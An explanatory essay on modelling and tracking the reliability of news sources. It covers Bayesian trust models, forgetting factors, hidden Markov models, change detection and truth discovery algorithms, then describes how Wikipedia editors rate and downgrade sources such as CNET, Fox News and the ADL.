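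In their second experiment, Merdes and colleagues gave the simulated readers the base rate as their starting belief. This sometimes helped. When the base rate was close to 0 or 1, the Olsson reader's average trust came close to the source's true reliability. It also did noticeably better than the other readers with sources that were wrong more often than right, though its errors remained large for many such sources. When the base rate was extreme and the source was highly reliable, the Olsson reader did worse than the reader with fixed trust, and worse than an Olsson reader that wasn't given the base rate. Its starting belief was so strong that the reports barely changed it. The right-hand columns of the table show this effect when the truth is surprising.

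### The bootstrapping problem

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem, which is how to accurately estimate a source's reliability from its own reports, without any record of checked claims, and use that estimate to judge the same reports.

More reports from a source may not help a reader decide whether a claim is true. Suppose a source answers the same question a million times and says yes 70% of the time. Either the claim is true and the source is right 70% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 30% of the time. Both explanations predict the same answers. If the reader started with a belief of 0.5 in the claim and a beta(2, 1) distribution over the source's reliability, the global method puts her belief at 0.7, because she initially gave a reliability of 0.7 more weight than one of 0.3, in a ratio of seven to three. More answers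 in the same proportion will not change her belief. Merdes and colleagues say that the initial estimate of reliability does not "wash out" as evidence accumulates, whereas an initial belief about a claim usually does.

An AI system could therefore use the complete log to avoid counting evidence twice, but not to decide whether to trust the source.

### Checked outcomes and expectations

The solution is to check some of the source's claims. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of estimating how reliable a source is. Outcome-based updating uses the source's track record, as the maker of the pregnancy test did. Expectation-based updating compares the source's claims with what the reader already believes, as both models do. In the paper's simulations, readers who misjudged their evidence still reached accurate beliefs under some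 conditions, but under others no strategy helped.

In a later paper from the same group, Hahn and colleagues say that a reader with plenty of independent evidence will approach the truth even if she badly misjudges its strength, provided she is right about which way it points. If she thinks a source is 90% accurate when it is only 60% accurate, she will be overconfident after three reports, but after hundreds of independent reports about the same claim she will probably be right. If the source is accurate less than half the time, she will probably be wrong, because she has misjudged which way its reports point.

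Expectation-based updating is attractive because it gives an answer even when nobody has checked the outcome. When the reader is certain (h is 1 or 0), it becomes outcome-based updating, because comparing a report with her belief is then the same as checking it. This suggests grading sources only on questions that are already settled.

When the question is still open, expectation-based updating can entrench an error. Suppose two people both trust a newspaper at 0.7 and read the same story, which one of them had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. By Bovens and Hartmann's formula, the first person's trust rises to 0.81 and the second's falls to 0.32. The newspaper then reports something on which both are undecided. The first person now believes it with probability 0.90 and the second with probability 0.66. Neither has caught the newspaper in a mistake, but whichever of them was wrong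 about the first story is now less able to judge the next.

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn and colleagues simulated how updating belief and trust together affects groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents. The agents all started undecided about one claim and received evidence for 50 time steps. The researchers called a group polarised if it ended with at least one agent more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false.

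Every agent had a "shadow" that received the same evidence but never communicated, so the effect of revising trust could be separated from the effect of talking. The shadows with fixed trust never polarised, while those that revised their trust sometimes did. Since nothing else differed, revising trust must have caused the split. Revising trust also did little to make beliefs more accurate. Communication made polarisation more common among both kinds of agent, and more so in larger groups.

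### Do people revise trust this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. Participants read that a person had made a claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some read a more expected claim, which recommended drinking plenty of fluids. The speaker was either someone who should know, such as a clinical nurse specialist, or someone less likely to know, such as a drug addict. Participants rated the claim or the speaker from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had said what.

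| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Average change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99 | Belief, after a reliable speaker | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) |
| 1a | 99 | Belief, after an unreliable speaker | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) |
| 1b | 131 | Trust, after an expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) |
| 1b | 131 | Trust, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) |
| 2a | 79 | Belief, after a reliable speaker | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
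| 2a | 79 | Belief, after an unreliable speaker | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, after an expected claim | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
| 2b | 79 | Trust, after an unexpected claim | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

The results support the idea that people judge a speaker partly by whether the claim sounds right. The evidence that an unexpected claim lowers trust is weaker, because the effect was clear in Experiment 1b but not in its repeat, Experiment 2b.

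In the fifth experiment (Experiment 3), which never mentioned reliability, 416 participants rated a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. Some first read an expected or unexpected claim from the same speaker, and others read no earlier claim. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Comparisons with the group that read no earlier claim were inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the expected claim raised ratings, the unexpected one lowered them, or both.

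Collins and colleagues think the results fit Olsson's model better because unreliable speakers made claims less convincing. If those speakers were randomisers, their reports should have had no effect. The results give Olsson's model some support, but a participant who finds cough advice less convincing from a drug addict may not think the addict's statements tend to be false. Participants may just have disliked being associated with the source. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so they can show whether people became more or less convinced but can't closely test either formula.

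The participants could not check any of the claims, and the simulations suggest that revising trust in this way on such weak evidence benefits them little.

### Why these models miss a change in the source

Neither model allows the source's reliability to change. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the source is always perfect or always a randomiser, and in Olsson's it has a single unknown reliability, x. The reader's estimate of that reliability changes as reports come in, but only because she is learning more about a quantity the model assumes is fixed.

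In Olsson's model, this makes a well-established source very slow to lose its reputation. If the reader can check every report, the model reduces to counting. Starting from a beta(2, 1) distribution, her mean trust after c correct reports and w wrong ones is

(c + 2) / (c + w + 3).

Suppose the newspaper was right in 180 of the 200 reports she checked before the sale, which puts her trust at 0.90. Under the new owner, its reports are right only half the time. After she checks another 200 reports, 100 of them wrong, her trust is still 0.70. If she had checked only 20 reports before the sale, with 18 right, her trust would have fallen to 0.70 after 20 more. A longer good record makes the model attribute the new errors to chance for longer.

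Bovens and Hartmann's model has the opposite problem. A perfect source can't make a mistake, so one error that the reader is certain of brings her trust to zero. The model then treats the ten good years before the sale as lucky guesses by a randomiser. Her trust stays at zero even if the newspaper rehires its reporters, because the formula multiplies it by r. If she is slightly unsure about the error, trust can recover, but the model still can't represent a newspaper that was good until January.

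If no outcomes are checked, she may not see any decline. Suppose the new owner prints three false stories on different subjects, each of which she thought 80% likely. With a at 0.5, her trust rises from 0.70 to 0.79, then 0.86, then 0.91. A party that has captured a source could raise the source's standing this way before printing the falsehood it cares about.

The global method ignores the order of reports, which Merdes and colleagues count in its favour but which is a drawback when reliability changes. A newspaper that publishes twenty correct reports and then twenty errors earns the same trust as one that does the reverse, although the first is probably getting worse and the second better. To tell them apart, a model needs some probability that reliability has changed since the last report, or at least a rule for discounting old reports. Tracking algorithms add such a probability or rule.

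## Algorithms for tracking a reliability that moves

Suppose the woman's newspaper got 95% of its reports right before the sale and gets only 60% right afterwards. She checked 200 reports before the sale and keeps checking every new one. A plain average of all her checks would react slowly to the decline, as Olsson's model does, so tracking algorithms give recent results more influence. With all of these algorithms, an estimate that reacts faster to a real decline also reacts more to a run of bad luck.

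### Counting with a forgetting factor

The simplest method is the counting from the last section, with r right reports and s wrong ones. If the reader starts with no opinion, her estimate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used this formula to rate buyers and sellers in online marketplaces, and added a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time a result arrives, both counts shrink before the new result goes in:

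r ← λr + 1 and s ← λs after a right report

r ← λr and s ← λs + 1 after a wrong one

A result that is n reports old therefore has weight λⁿ. In one of their examples, a seller gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. With λ = 1, old ratings keep their full weight, and the seller's estimated reliability falls to 0.5 only after the last bad rating. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating and ends at 0.14.

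Forgetting also limits how sure the reader can become. The two counts can never add up to more than 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 when λ is 0.95, so she is never surer than she would be after 20 checks with no forgetting. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends keeping this uncertainty separate from the score, as u = 2/(r + s + 2). A newcomer with no record and a researcher with 50 good and 50 bad results both have a score of 0.5, but u is 1 for the newcomer and 0.02 for the researcher.

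An exponential average works in the same way but leaves out the starting counts:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × result,

where the result is 1 for a right report and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average course of the newspaper reader's estimate after the sale, starting from 0.95.

| Reports since the sale | Plain average | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
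| 20 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

If she stops relying on the paper when her estimate falls below 0.8, she will typically stop after 11 reports with λ = 0.95, 56 with λ = 0.99, and 150 with the plain average.

The faster estimate is also noisier. Once it has settled around the true reliability p, its standard error is

√[p(1 − p)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)].

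For a source whose true reliability is p = 0.6, the standard deviation of the exponentially weighted average is about 0.08 with λ = 0.95 and about 0.035 with λ = 0.99. With λ = 0.95, the estimate will often be as low as 0.52 or as high as 0.68 even when the source's reliability hasn't changed.

The best forgetting factor, λ, depends on how often sources change. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) derived a formula for the error that forgetting causes and applied it to a source that moves between four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. When the source was more likely to change state than to stay in the same one, forgetting only made the estimate worse, because recent results were little help in predicting the next one. Forgetting helped when changes were rare, but the error then depended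 heavily on the choice of λ. They mention an earlier suggestion to set λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays the same. Nobody had explained how to find m, which is difficult when users don't know in advance when a source will change, as when a newspaper is sold.

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in how often to update trust. The experiment trained programs to control simulated robots while corrupting some of the rewards the programs learned from. A second process estimated how far to trust the rewards, based on how steadily the program was learning. When this process updated its estimate very often, trust became erratic, and when it updated rarely, trust lagged behind changes in the rewards. An intermediate interval worked best. The paper describes this comparison only in words, and its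 main runs used an interval of 1,000 steps out of 300,000. That figure can't be used to decide how often to re-rate a newspaper, but the pattern is what the arithmetic above would predict.

### A source that switches between states

A forgetting factor discounts old results at the same rate whether or not the source has changed. A hidden Markov model instead assumes that the source is in one of a few states, each with its own reliability, and occasionally switches between them. The reader can't see the state, so she infers it from the results.

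Suppose the newspaper has a good state, in which 95% of its reports are right, and a bad state, in which 60% are. It has a 1% chance of switching, in either direction, after each report. The reader keeps one number, g, her probability that the paper is in its good state, and updates it in two steps:

1. After a right report, she multiplies g by 0.95 and 1 − g by 0.60. After a wrong one, she multiplies them by 0.05 and 0.40. She then rescales the two so that they add up to 1.
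2. To allow for a switch, she replaces g with 0.99g + 0.01(1 − g).

If g starts at 0.97, one error lowers it to 0.80, a second in a row to 0.33, and a third to 0.07. She then expects the next report to be right with probability 0.62. An exponential average with λ = 0.95 would still be at 0.81 after the same three errors. If five right reports follow the first error instead, g climbs back to 0.95. The model can therefore react sharply to a cluster of errors and very little to an isolated one. It also lets a source recover, which Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't.

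The model does well in the example partly because it is given the two reliabilities and the switching rate. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, estimated these values from past results with the Baum-Welch algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make the observed history more probable. The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. In their simulations, which again used a source with four states, a two-state model predicted better than forgetting when the source changed often. When the source changed rarely, forgetting with a well-chosen λ did slightly better. Most publishers probably change rarely, which favours forgetting, the simpler method, if someone can choose λ well.

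### Detecting a change

Another approach is to keep the full record until there is good evidence of a change, then start a new one. The Page-Hinkley test looks for that evidence with a running total. For each report, the reader takes the result (1 or 0), subtracts the average of all results so far, adds a small tolerance, and puts the resulting value into the total. She raises an alarm when the total falls far enough below its highest point.

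With a tolerance of 0.05, each right report from the 95% newspaper adds about 0.10 to the total and each wrong one subtracts about 0.90. The total drifts upwards before the sale and falls by about 0.3 per report just after it. If the alarm is set to sound after a fall of 12, it will typically sound about 46 reports after the sale. Halving that threshold shortens the delay to about 22 reports but causes more false alarms. Once the alarm sounds, the reader can discard the old record, including the 200 checks that kept her estimate high.

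Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, tested a program that drops a source when it detects a change in the source's reliability. In their simulations, each program repeatedly chose one of ten service providers until it had 500 successes. Some of the providers changed, for instance by becoming permanently bad or alternating between good and bad periods. The program with change detection had significantly fewer failures than one with a forgetting factor in 13 of 20 settings, and significantly more in one.

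This is weaker evidence for change detection than it sounds. The changing providers' success rates fell from 70–90% to 10–30%, a much larger fall than the newspaper's. The competing program used λ = 0.8, which gives it a memory of about five results. The researchers don't report trying other values, although they tuned their own alarm threshold on one of the settings. The same experiments also cast doubt on hidden Markov models, which had more failures than the forgetting factor in most settings. Some of the earlier evidence for these models, Parhizkar and colleagues point out, came from tests with a single provider, and a program learns less about each provider when it can choose among ten.

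### Dividing weight among several sources

When several sources answer the same questions, a reader may care less about each one's exact reliability than about which to follow now. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed algorithms for this problem, the best known of which is fixed share. It divides a total weight of 1 among the sources and uses the weights to combine their answers. Once the correct answer is known, it updates them:

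1. Each source loses weight according to how wrong it was. A simple rule halves the weight for each mistake. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. Each source gives up a small fraction α of its weight, which the other sources share equally.

The second step keeps a source with a bad record from losing all its influence. Suppose that over 200 claims newspaper A is right 95% of the time and newspaper B 60%, and then their accuracy rates swap. By the time of the swap, B has made about 70 more mistakes than A. Without sharing, A would have to make 70 more mistakes than B before the weights were level again, which would take about another 200 claims. With α = 0.01, B's weight never falls below 0.01, so seven extra mistakes by A are enough to level the weights, which takes about 20 claims.

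The algorithm comes with a mathematical guarantee. It compares the reader with someone who, in hindsight, has split the claims into segments and followed the best source in each, a comparison that *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) sets out step by step. Adamskiy (2014), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, writes out the limit on the reader's extra loss:

ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) − (m − 1) ln α − (T − m) ln(1 − α),

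where N is the number of sources, T the number of claims and m the number of segments. Loss here is logarithmic, so a forecast that gave the correct answer a probability q costs −ln q, and a coin-toss forecast costs 0.69. With ten sources, 1,000 claims, three changes and α = 0.003, the extra loss is at most about 29, the cost of 42 coin tosses. With 10,000 claims and α = 0.0003, it is still only about 36.

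Setting α this well requires knowing how many changes there will be. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) shows that the reader can instead use α = 1/t at the t-th claim and get nearly the same guarantee, however many claims or changes there are.

The guarantee holds however the sources behave, even if an opponent chooses every answer. But if all the sources are bad, an algorithm can do nearly as well as the best of them and still do badly. Herbster and Warmuth also note that their algorithms don't identify the best segments, so the reader can't use them to learn when a source changed. And the guarantee covers only total loss, so if a party captures a newspaper to plant one important falsehood, that falsehood adds about as much to the loss as a wrong football score.

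### When some claims go unchecked

The methods described so far need a checked result for every report. In practice, a system often learns whether a claim was right only if it used or checked the claim. Samani and Atkeson point out that a system that stops checking a trusted component won't detect its decline, and one that stops using a distrusted component won't detect its improvement. Parhizkar and colleagues' program had the second problem, because it would return to a dropped provider only after dropping all ten, which never happened. It did worse than forgetting in only one setting, where 80% of the providers turned bad and later recovered. There it failed 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for forgetting.

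The remedy is to keep checking a random sample of every source's claims, including those of sources the system no longer uses. Results come slowly when the system checks only a small share of claims. If it checks 5% of a distrusted newspaper's reports, it will need about 400 reports to get 20 results.

Systems also tend to check surprising claims more often than routine ones, which biases their estimates of a source's accuracy. Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 surprising reports, of which 60% are right, and 800 routine ones, of which 95% are right. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If the system checks all the surprising reports and a random tenth of the routine ones, 196 of the 280 reports it checks will be right, or 70%. Propensity weighting divides each result by the probability that the system would check that report, so each checked routine report counts ten times and the estimate returns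 to 88%. The correction works only if every report had some chance of being checked and that chance is known.

Results can also arrive late, as when a forecaster's predictions take two years to resolve. Changing λ can't shorten that wait, but the system should at least record each result under the date of the original claim, so that a late correction to a December report doesn't count against the owner who took over in January.

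### Estimating reliability without checked answers

The last section showed that a reader can't determine one source's reliability from its own reports alone. With several independent sources, she can learn something from how often they agree. Suppose websites A and B answer the same yes-or-no questions with accuracies a and b, and each errs equally often on true and false claims. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

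agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose there is a third website, C. If A and B agree on 82% of questions, and each agrees with C on 58%, the three products are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16. The accuracies must then be either 90% for A and B and 60% for C, or 10% for A and B and 40% for C. If the reader assumes that most websites are right more often than not, she can rule out the second solution without checking any answers.

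Truth discovery algorithms apply this idea to large collections of conflicting claims. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced in 2007, starts by giving every website the same trust score. It computes a confidence for each claim from the trust scores of the websites that make it, then resets each website's trust score to the average confidence of its claims, and repeats until the trust scores barely change. In the basic version, a claim made by two websites with trust scores of 0.9 gets a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The full version also adjusts for claims that support or contradict one another.

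Google researchers applied a related method, which they called Knowledge-Based Trust, to the web in a 2015 paper. They used software to extract 2.8 billion facts from web pages, then used those facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Extraction software makes many mistakes, so their model estimated separately whether a page really made a claim and whether the claim was true. Otherwise, a page could get a bad rating because the software had misread it.

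All these methods are vulnerable to shared errors. If B copies A, they agree on every question, and the equations above give both an accuracy of 100%, however often A is wrong. Truth discovery systems therefore often include some form of copy detection. Changes in reliability can also lead to wrong ratings. If A and B both decline because the same company has bought them and supplies their stories, C will disagree with them more often and may look like the one that got worse.

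The truth can also change. A directory that lists a restaurant's old address may have been right last year. In 2009, Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava extended truth discovery to such cases by estimating a history of values for each fact. Their method rates a source on how many of the true values it ever reports, how often its updates are correct, and how quickly it updates after a change. A slow but careful directory gets a different rating from a careless one, even when both show the wrong address on a given day.

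### How publishers differ from simulated sources

In most of these models, errors are independent as long as the source stays in the same state, but a newspaper's errors are often correlated. If five stories rely on one forged council document, the reader will record five errors, and a hidden Markov model will treat them as strong evidence of a bad state, even though they amount to one mistake.

The models also usually give a source a single reliability for everything it publishes. If a captor falsifies only the 2% of reports that concern its own business, the newspaper's accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%, which is well within the noise of the faster exponential average. Tracking each topic separately would help, but dividing 200 checks among ten topics leaves the reader with only about 20 for each.

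Simulated sources also tend to follow preset rules, but a publisher can adapt to the algorithm that rates it. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed measuring how reputation systems respond to a strategic agent that tries to maximise its own gain, which is a harder test than random switching.

Publishers are easier to track than simulated sources in one respect, because changes in their reliability often leave evidence outside the track record. A reader who learns of the sale in January can raise her switching probability that day, or start a new record, without waiting for 20 errors. Simulations that supply only right and wrong results can't show how much such news helps.

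### Should trust fall faster than it rises?

Many people think trust should be hard to earn and easy to lose. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), a paper on networks of connected machines, builds this into the beta formula by using two forgetting factors. The factor for good behaviour is smaller, so good results fade sooner than bad ones.

The main argument for this is that a source can exploit a quick recovery. With a single λ of 0.95, a newspaper whose rating has fallen to 0.60 can get back to 0.90 with about 27 correct reports in a row, even if they are all about the weather. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales first.

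But with unequal forgetting, the rating no longer estimates reliability. Suppose λ is 0.95 for right reports and 0.99 for wrong ones. For a source that is always 95% accurate, r settles around 19 and s around 5, so its rating is about 0.77. A source that is always 60% accurate gets about 0.24. A reader who used these ratings in Bayes' rule would treat the second source's reports as evidence against their claims, although they are weak evidence in favour.

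It seems better to keep the estimate accurate and apply caution when deciding whether to act on a claim. If acting on a false claim does four times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the reader should act only when the claim's probability is above 0.8. She can also make it harder for sources to gain a reputation from unimportant claims by giving more weight to checks on important ones, much as Jøsang and Ismail allow ratings to count for more when the transaction is worth more. To catch sources that repeatedly build up trust and then abuse it, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* suggests comparing recent behaviour with the long-term record, which requires keeping the old results.

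Slow recovery does most harm to sources that have really improved, and to readers who depend on them because nobody else covers their town. It can also penalize a newspaper for publishing corrections, since these make its errors easy to count, while a newspaper that leaves its errors uncorrected may keep a clean record. Even when all sources have the same forgetting factor, λ, small publishers recover more slowly because old errors lose weight with each new check, not with time. With λ = 0.99, an old error loses half its weight after 69 further checks, which takes about seven weeks for a national broadcaster checked ten times a week and about seven years for a local paper checked ten times a year.

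## How Wikipedia editors rate sources and revise the ratings

The tracking algorithms need reports that someone has marked right or wrong, but hardly anyone keeps such records for newspapers and websites. Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate sources without them. Anyone can add a claim to the encyclopedia, but the claim should rest on a reliable published source, so editors often argue about which sources qualify. Since 2018 they have summarised the most frequent arguments in the perennial sources list, a public table with a rating for each source, the reasons for it and links to the discussions. The discussions stay online, so outsiders can see how a large group changed its mind about a source and how long it took.

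### How a source gets a rating

Most ratings begin on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors ask whether a source is good enough for a particular statement in a particular article. They don't have to reach a general verdict. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 426* (2024), one editor asks about a religious review site but isn't sure how anyone would use it, and another replies that editors needn't decide anything yet.

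If a source keeps coming up, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal discussion that usually offers four options: generally reliable, usable with additional considerations, generally unreliable, or deprecated. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then writes a closing statement. Under the rules of Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (2025), consensus depends on the weight of policy-based arguments, not simply the number of votes. For example, one editor who shows that a newspaper invented a quotation should count for more than ten who merely dislike the paper.

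Wikipedia's perennial sources list uses five ratings:

| Rating | Usual grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | A reputation for checking facts and correcting errors | Editors can normally cite it within its areas of expertise |
| Marginally reliable | Editors disagreed, or agreed that it is reliable only in some circumstances | Editors decide case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Poor fact-checking, no editorial team, or content written by users | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about living people |
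| Deprecated | A request for comment decided to stop most uses | Software may warn editors who cite it, but they can dismiss the warning |
| Blacklisted | Persistent abuse, usually link spam | Software blocks the link unless someone grants an exception |

Blacklisting can accompany any of the other ratings and isn't a measure of accuracy. The petition site Change.org, for example, is on the blacklist because people used Wikipedia to canvass for petitions.

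A source needs either one uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard or two significant discussions to enter the list. A noticeboard discussion can count as significant with only two participants if its heading names the source. Sources that nobody disputes stay off the list, whether they are excellent or so poor that nobody tries to cite them.

Wikipedia's instructions for the list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, tell editors how to weigh conflicting discussions. A new request for comment overrides ordinary discussions and replaces an older request wherever the two disagree. Among ordinary discussions, editors should give more weight to those that are newer, more detailed or have more participants. Giving newer discussions more weight resembles using a forgetting factor, but without numerical weights, while a new request for comment is closer to starting a new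 record after an alarm.

Anyone can reopen a question about a source if circumstances have changed or new evidence has appeared, but editors may treat repeated challenges to a strong, recent consensus as disruptive. If nobody has discussed a source on the noticeboard for four calendar years, the list usually marks its discussions as stale. The old rating still applies unless there is reason to think something has changed. If a source gets better or worse, the new rating doesn't apply to what it published before the change. The December reports from the woman's newspaper, published before its sale, would keep their good rating even after editors had downgraded those from March.

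### Two long disputes

The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in February 2017. Supporters cited its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. Some opponents replied that it was reliable on certain subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2019, but the argument about its past reliability had some effect. The paper's entry in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, a page of Wikipedia's perennial sources list from June 2025, lets editors use old articles in a historical context, though it gives no date for when the paper became unreliable. The entry also warns that the paper's website, dailymail.co.uk, is not a trustworthy record of what the paper printed.

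The Daily Mail also uses the address dailymail.com, which once belonged to the Charleston Daily Mail, an unrelated American newspaper. Wikipedia still contains links to the American paper's articles, so a program that rated sources by web address alone would mark down those articles for the British paper's errors.

Fox News's rating fell more gradually. In 2010 editors decided that it was politically biased but generally reliable. In July 2020 they stopped treating it as generally reliable on politics and science. Cohen (2020) reports in *Why Wikipedia Decided to Stop Calling Fox a 'Reliable' Source* that a panel of administrators announced the decision, which did not apply to other topics.

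Two years later, an editor proposed downgrading Fox further. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385* records the discussion, which lasted from 30 July to 22 September 2022. Critics of Fox listed failed fact checks, manipulated images and misleading headlines. The proposer also cited press reports that the website had a new head and that Fox had laid off staff from its research and fact-checking division. Elizabeth Fricker ranks this kind of evidence above a track record alone, because it helps explain why a source might have become less accurate.

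Defenders replied that all major outlets make errors, and that many of the examples came from headlines or talk shows, which Wikipedia already treated as unreliable. One said nobody had shown a major change in the Fox website's editorial standards since the previous decision. Several critics also argued that marginal ratings waste volunteers' time, because an editor who must check each Fox article against a better source might as well cite the better source.

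The closer gave somewhat less weight to the arguments about talk shows, because these are clearly opinion programmes, but did not substantially discount the examples from headlines. Fox remained marginally reliable on politics and science, now because editors agreed that it did not qualify as generally reliable, whereas in 2020 they had failed to agree. By June 2024 editors rated it "generally unreliable" on both subjects.

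Fox's rating fell in steps over about 14 years, but that doesn't show that its accuracy fell in the same way, because editors may have become stricter. The editor who closed the 2022 discussion noted that Wikipedia's guideline barely specifies how reliable a source has to be, and that the participants disagreed about it.

### Splitting a rating by date or topic

A source whose reliability has declined can have a separate rating for each period. Editors rate Newsweek as marginally reliable after 2013, the year IBT Media bought the magazine. The technology site CNET has three entries.

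| CNET articles published | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Generally reliable on technology | The marketing company Red Ventures had not yet bought the site |
| October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus | Executives pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers |
| From November 2022 | Generally unreliable | An AI tool produced articles full of errors, and the concerns about advertisers remained |

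The downgrade came in February 2023, about 28 months after the first dividing date and three months after the second. Editors acted within about a month of the press exposing the AI articles in January 2023. For the rest of the 28 months, they had usually treated CNET as an ordinary reliable source on technology. Counting from the sale may overstate the delay. In hindsight, the sale is a convenient dividing line because everyone can agree on its date, but editorial standards probably didn't collapse that day.

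The new ratings also covered articles that Wikipedia had already cited. An editor who cited a new CNET article in 2021 had no obvious reason to doubt it, but two years later the citation needed rechecking. A forgetting factor lowers the estimate for future reports but doesn't show which old conclusions need checking. The dated entries do, if someone has recorded when each cited article appeared.

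Editors have since changed the dates of CNET's "generally unreliable" period. According to *AI-generated articles prompt Wikipedia to downgrade CNET's reliability rating*, a 2024 news report, the period then covered only November 2022 to January 2023. By June 2025, after two more requests for comment, it had no end date.

CNET changed owners again on 1 October 2024, when the publisher Ziff Davis acquired it, according to EncycloReader, which republishes Wikipedia articles. In June 2025 the entry said that the reasons for the low rating might no longer apply, but the rating was still in force. Keeping it seems reasonable, since a new owner gives editors a reason to doubt the old rating but doesn't show that the articles have improved.

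Editors have also asked whether an owner's bad record should count against its sites. A 2024 proposal in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430* would have rated most of Red Ventures' sites together, but only for what they published while the company owned them. It left out Metacritic, TV Guide and GameSpot, which Red Ventures had sold in 2022. An owner's record can be misleading, however. Editors rate the fact-checking site Check Your Fact generally reliable because it has an independent newsroom, even though it belongs to the Daily Caller, which Wikipedia deprecated for publishing false information.

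Wikipedia editors rate the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, differently by topic. Until 2024 they rated it generally reliable, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. After 120 editors discussed it again between April and June 2024, the rating changed to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism. The rating remained "generally reliable" on other subjects, including hate groups in the United States.

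The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. Editors also cited a change in the ADL's methods, after which it classified pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the downgrade. Editors rate the ADL's database of hate symbols separately. They consider it reliable on whether a symbol exists and on simple facts about it, but not on the symbol's history.

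An AI system could keep its own ratings in this form, with the dates and topics they cover, the reasons for them and links to the evidence. The reasons are especially useful when a source changes again. CNET's entry lists an AI tool and pressure from advertisers as reasons for its rating, so an editor can investigate whether the new owner has stopped both. With only a reliability score of 0.6, she would not know what to investigate. Reasons and dates also allow the system to add a warning to a source without downgrading it. BuzzFeed News, which closed in 2023, is still rated generally reliable, but its entry mentions that some editors advise more caution with articles published after the layoffs of January 2019.

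### What happens to citations after a downgrade

In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues measured whether editors act on the ratings. They compiled 4.2 million English Wikipedia citations to listed sources, with the dates editors added and removed them. For deprecated and blacklisted sources, they compared how long citations lasted in the year before the decision and the year after.

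The median lifespan fell from 146 days to 45, and the age by which editors had removed three quarters of the citations fell from 248 days to 176. Because a lifespan ends with a removal, these figures provide little information about citations that nobody removed. The main analysis also leaves out the Daily Mail and The Sun, another British tabloid, because editors had argued about their status several times. Citations to those two papers tended to last much longer, so including them would probably make the decline look smaller.

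Some evidence suggests that the ratings caused the removals. The share of articles citing a deprecated or blacklisted source fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% afterwards, while the share citing a site on media scholar Melissa Zimdars's separate list of misleading news sites stayed at 0.65%. If editors had become more careful about all sources, both figures should have fallen. However, in a sample of the 10,000 most-viewed articles, the proportion of citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources had begun to fall in 2016, two years before the list.

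When a source is deprecated, editors can also add it to a filter that warns people who cite it, and to the list used by a program that automatically reverts new links. These tools may cause some of the effect that Baigutanova and colleagues attribute to the ratings. Their study measures how quickly citations disappeared, not whether the articles became more accurate.

### Ratings in other languages

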